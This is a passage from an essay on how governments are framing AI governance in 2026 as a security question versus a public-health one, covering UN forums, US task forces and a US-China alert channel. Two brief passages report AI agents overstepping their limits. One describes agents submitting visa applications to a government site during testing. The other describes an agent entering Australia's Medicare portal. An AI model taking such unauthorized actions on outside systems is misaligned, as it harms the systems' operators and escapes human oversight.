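The Geneva meeting was the UN's first forum on governing AI, and companies, academics and civil society could take part alongside governments. In interviews published before it opened, the two diplomats who chaired it spoke largely about development (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said that poorer countries feared falling too far behind to catch up, because two countries have nearly all the leading developers. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned that scientists could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm.

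The Security Council heard from a much narrower group in September. According to IPS Journal, the speakers apart from member states were the heads of AI companies and Bengio, the only one from outside the industry. No women or civil society representatives spoke. Many members said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. British officials had similarly worried, in private, about its authority over AIDS in 2000. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries want independent evaluations, an international agency and mandatory risk assessments before companies release models. This is close to what Robinson and Üzümcü propose, but the Council did not take up their plan.

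Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the scientific panel with Bengio, had said nearly the same before the Geneva meeting, though she was arguing for action and he was arguing for restraint. Early public-health work on cholera and smoking contradicts them both. If the health comparison had carried much weight in these meetings, someone would probably have pointed this out.

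### An accord and a task force

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", though it is not legally enforceable. He also told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The new term makes the technology sound more formidable, but Trump describes it as almost entirely good and sees the main danger as China overtaking the United States.

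Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, with the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as its head. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them is a health official. The group has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. Its charter also calls for it to examine how the government could respond better to AI incidents "under existing authorities", so it is not seeking emergency powers, at least at first.

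Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). In the terms of securitization theory, the referent object (what is to be protected) is America's lead over its rivals, and the threat is losing that lead.

Two weeks later, Clayton, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, sounded more like a regulator. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during testing, and he cited this as a reason to consider making incident reports mandatory. He described systems that hack websites in terms of product liability, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible." But he is now the intelligence director, and intelligence agencies classify much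 of what they handle. In 2020, classified meetings on the coronavirus shut out experts without clearances. If AI incident reports went through his office, the hospitals and software companies that need to repair the same flaws might not see them.

The Justice Department has been more explicit about whom it sees as a threat. On November 5, it announced its own task force to target foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI. The task force includes the FBI and the department's national security division, and will use ordinary prosecutions and lawsuits. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, it absorbs a group formed in January to challenge state AI laws in court. The same body will therefore pursue hostile foreign governments and may also contest state laws on everyday harms, such as those from companion chatbots. Congress could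 take the opposite approach, since Democrats won majorities in the November elections and are likely to investigate the AI companies, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for urgent warnings about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Four days after the agreement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

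Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also handles the trade talks, speaks publicly for the American side of the dialogue with China. In a speech on November 10, he said that the two countries expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that AI should remain under human control. The source for the military commitment so far is therefore Bessent.

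An alert channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the duty to notify WHO, except that only those two governments receive the warning, though other countries could be the ones at risk. When an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, a message from Washington to Beijing would not have helped the Australian government.

### The case for a security framing

Supporters of security language expect it to bring speed and money, and to reach governments that ignore other arguments.

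An IPS Journal article that objects to how the Security Council framed AI offers some evidence on how quickly governments can build institutions. Governments quickly founded the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and in 1989 they set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. These examples show that alarm leads governments to build institutions, but not that they need to call the problem a matter of national security, since an oil shortage frightens voters whatever it is called.

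The evidence that security framing attracts money is weaker. Britain compared its AI taskforce to a vaccine program when it gave the taskforce £100 million, almost two years before adding "security" to the name. The new name may have protected the budget from cuts, but that would be hard to prove.

The argument about unreceptive governments is the strongest of these. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States would not accept any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Yet he had agreed to the alert channel and, according to Bessent, to human control over military uses. Advocates who had spoken to his administration only about fairness or public health would probably have achieved less.

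Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a government can protect other countries while pursuing its own interests. If the United States makes AI companies block requests for help with biological weapons, people everywhere are safer. If it makes them guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. The paper's historical example is the United States giving up its biological weapons program out of self-interest before governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The example is less reassuring than the paper suggests, because the Soviet Union joined the convention but kept making biological weapons, including smallpox.

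### Sears and the case against

Critics of security language fear that it encourages an arms race. Clayton's remark illustrates the concern, because a government that believes safety depends on being first has little reason to slow down for tests. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention a worse possibility, in which a country attacks a rival's data centers to stop it from gaining a decisive lead.

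The other common objection is that security politics leaves out most of the world, as the Council's list of speakers and the two-country alert channel show. Speaking for all of humanity does not automatically solve this. Hobson and Corry point out that powerful states have long decided who counted as fully human or civilized, and have justified violence in humanity's name.

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued against national security framing in his dissertation, which examined why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone, such as nuclear weapons and climate change. He concluded that success depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete, according to the abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*. When they compete, each treats the danger as a matter of its own security and tries to gain an advantage from it. In 1946,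 for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and both went on to build large arsenals. Appeals to national security have an advantage over appeals to humanity's security because a nation usually has a recognizable opponent, while humanity as a whole does not.

If Sears is right, security framing prevents the cooperation most needed to address AI risk. But rivalry might cause both the national framing and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the framing would achieve little. Smallpox eradication is consistent with both explanations. The superpowers cooperated on it despite their rivalry, which fits the framing explanation because neither had described the disease as a threat to its survival. But smallpox vaccine also gave neither side a military advantage, so they had little to compete over.

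Sears's cases are also few, and deciding whether a response was sufficient takes a lot of judgment. The ozone layer and biological weapons count as at least partial successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, think no attempt at macrosecuritization has yet succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. They look for the reason in how people think about time, since calling a threat existential means claiming that humanity's time may run out. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, notes that national security and the survival of humanity are often intertwined, since a state that neglects humanity's survival will eventually lose its own security. That gives rivals a selfish reason to cooperate, though it did not stop the nuclear arms race.

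Sears's theory suggests watching whether the US and Chinese governments come to see the same danger in AI. Both already fear cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI-designed biological weapons, but they disagree about chips and regulation, and each still has reason to want stronger models than the other's.

### A late start for a health framing

AI safety became a security issue mainly through fears of misuse, which the United States and China share. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. President Biden's executive order on AI listed both, along with critical infrastructure, and Britain's renamed AI Security Institute put weapons and cyberattacks at the top of its agenda. Rivalry over AI was a security issue earlier, as Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose report often mentioned China, in 2018.

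Biological misuse is the AI risk where health agencies would have the strongest claim to a role, but it is also where public health is most closely tied to security. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, public health work on it has involved emergency drug approvals, stockpiles and defense laboratories. A health ministry that joined the discussion of AI in this area would find these emergency arrangements already in place, and would probably be the junior partner to security agencies.

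Security agencies have shown much less interest in chatbots that harm vulnerable users or in software that discriminates. Britain's AI Security Institute has stopped focusing on bias, and in the United States, state governments and courts have done the most to address harm from chatbots. Health officials could still take the lead on these harms, unless the Justice Department gets the state laws addressing them struck down first.

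The framing of incidents involving AI agents is less settled. Clayton has described them as product failures, while the Justice Department's task force is looking for hostile actors. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the start of February 2027, and its recommendations on incident reporting may decide which description prevails. Trump has said it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Hospitals may qualify as infrastructure, but he did not mention doctors or public health agencies.
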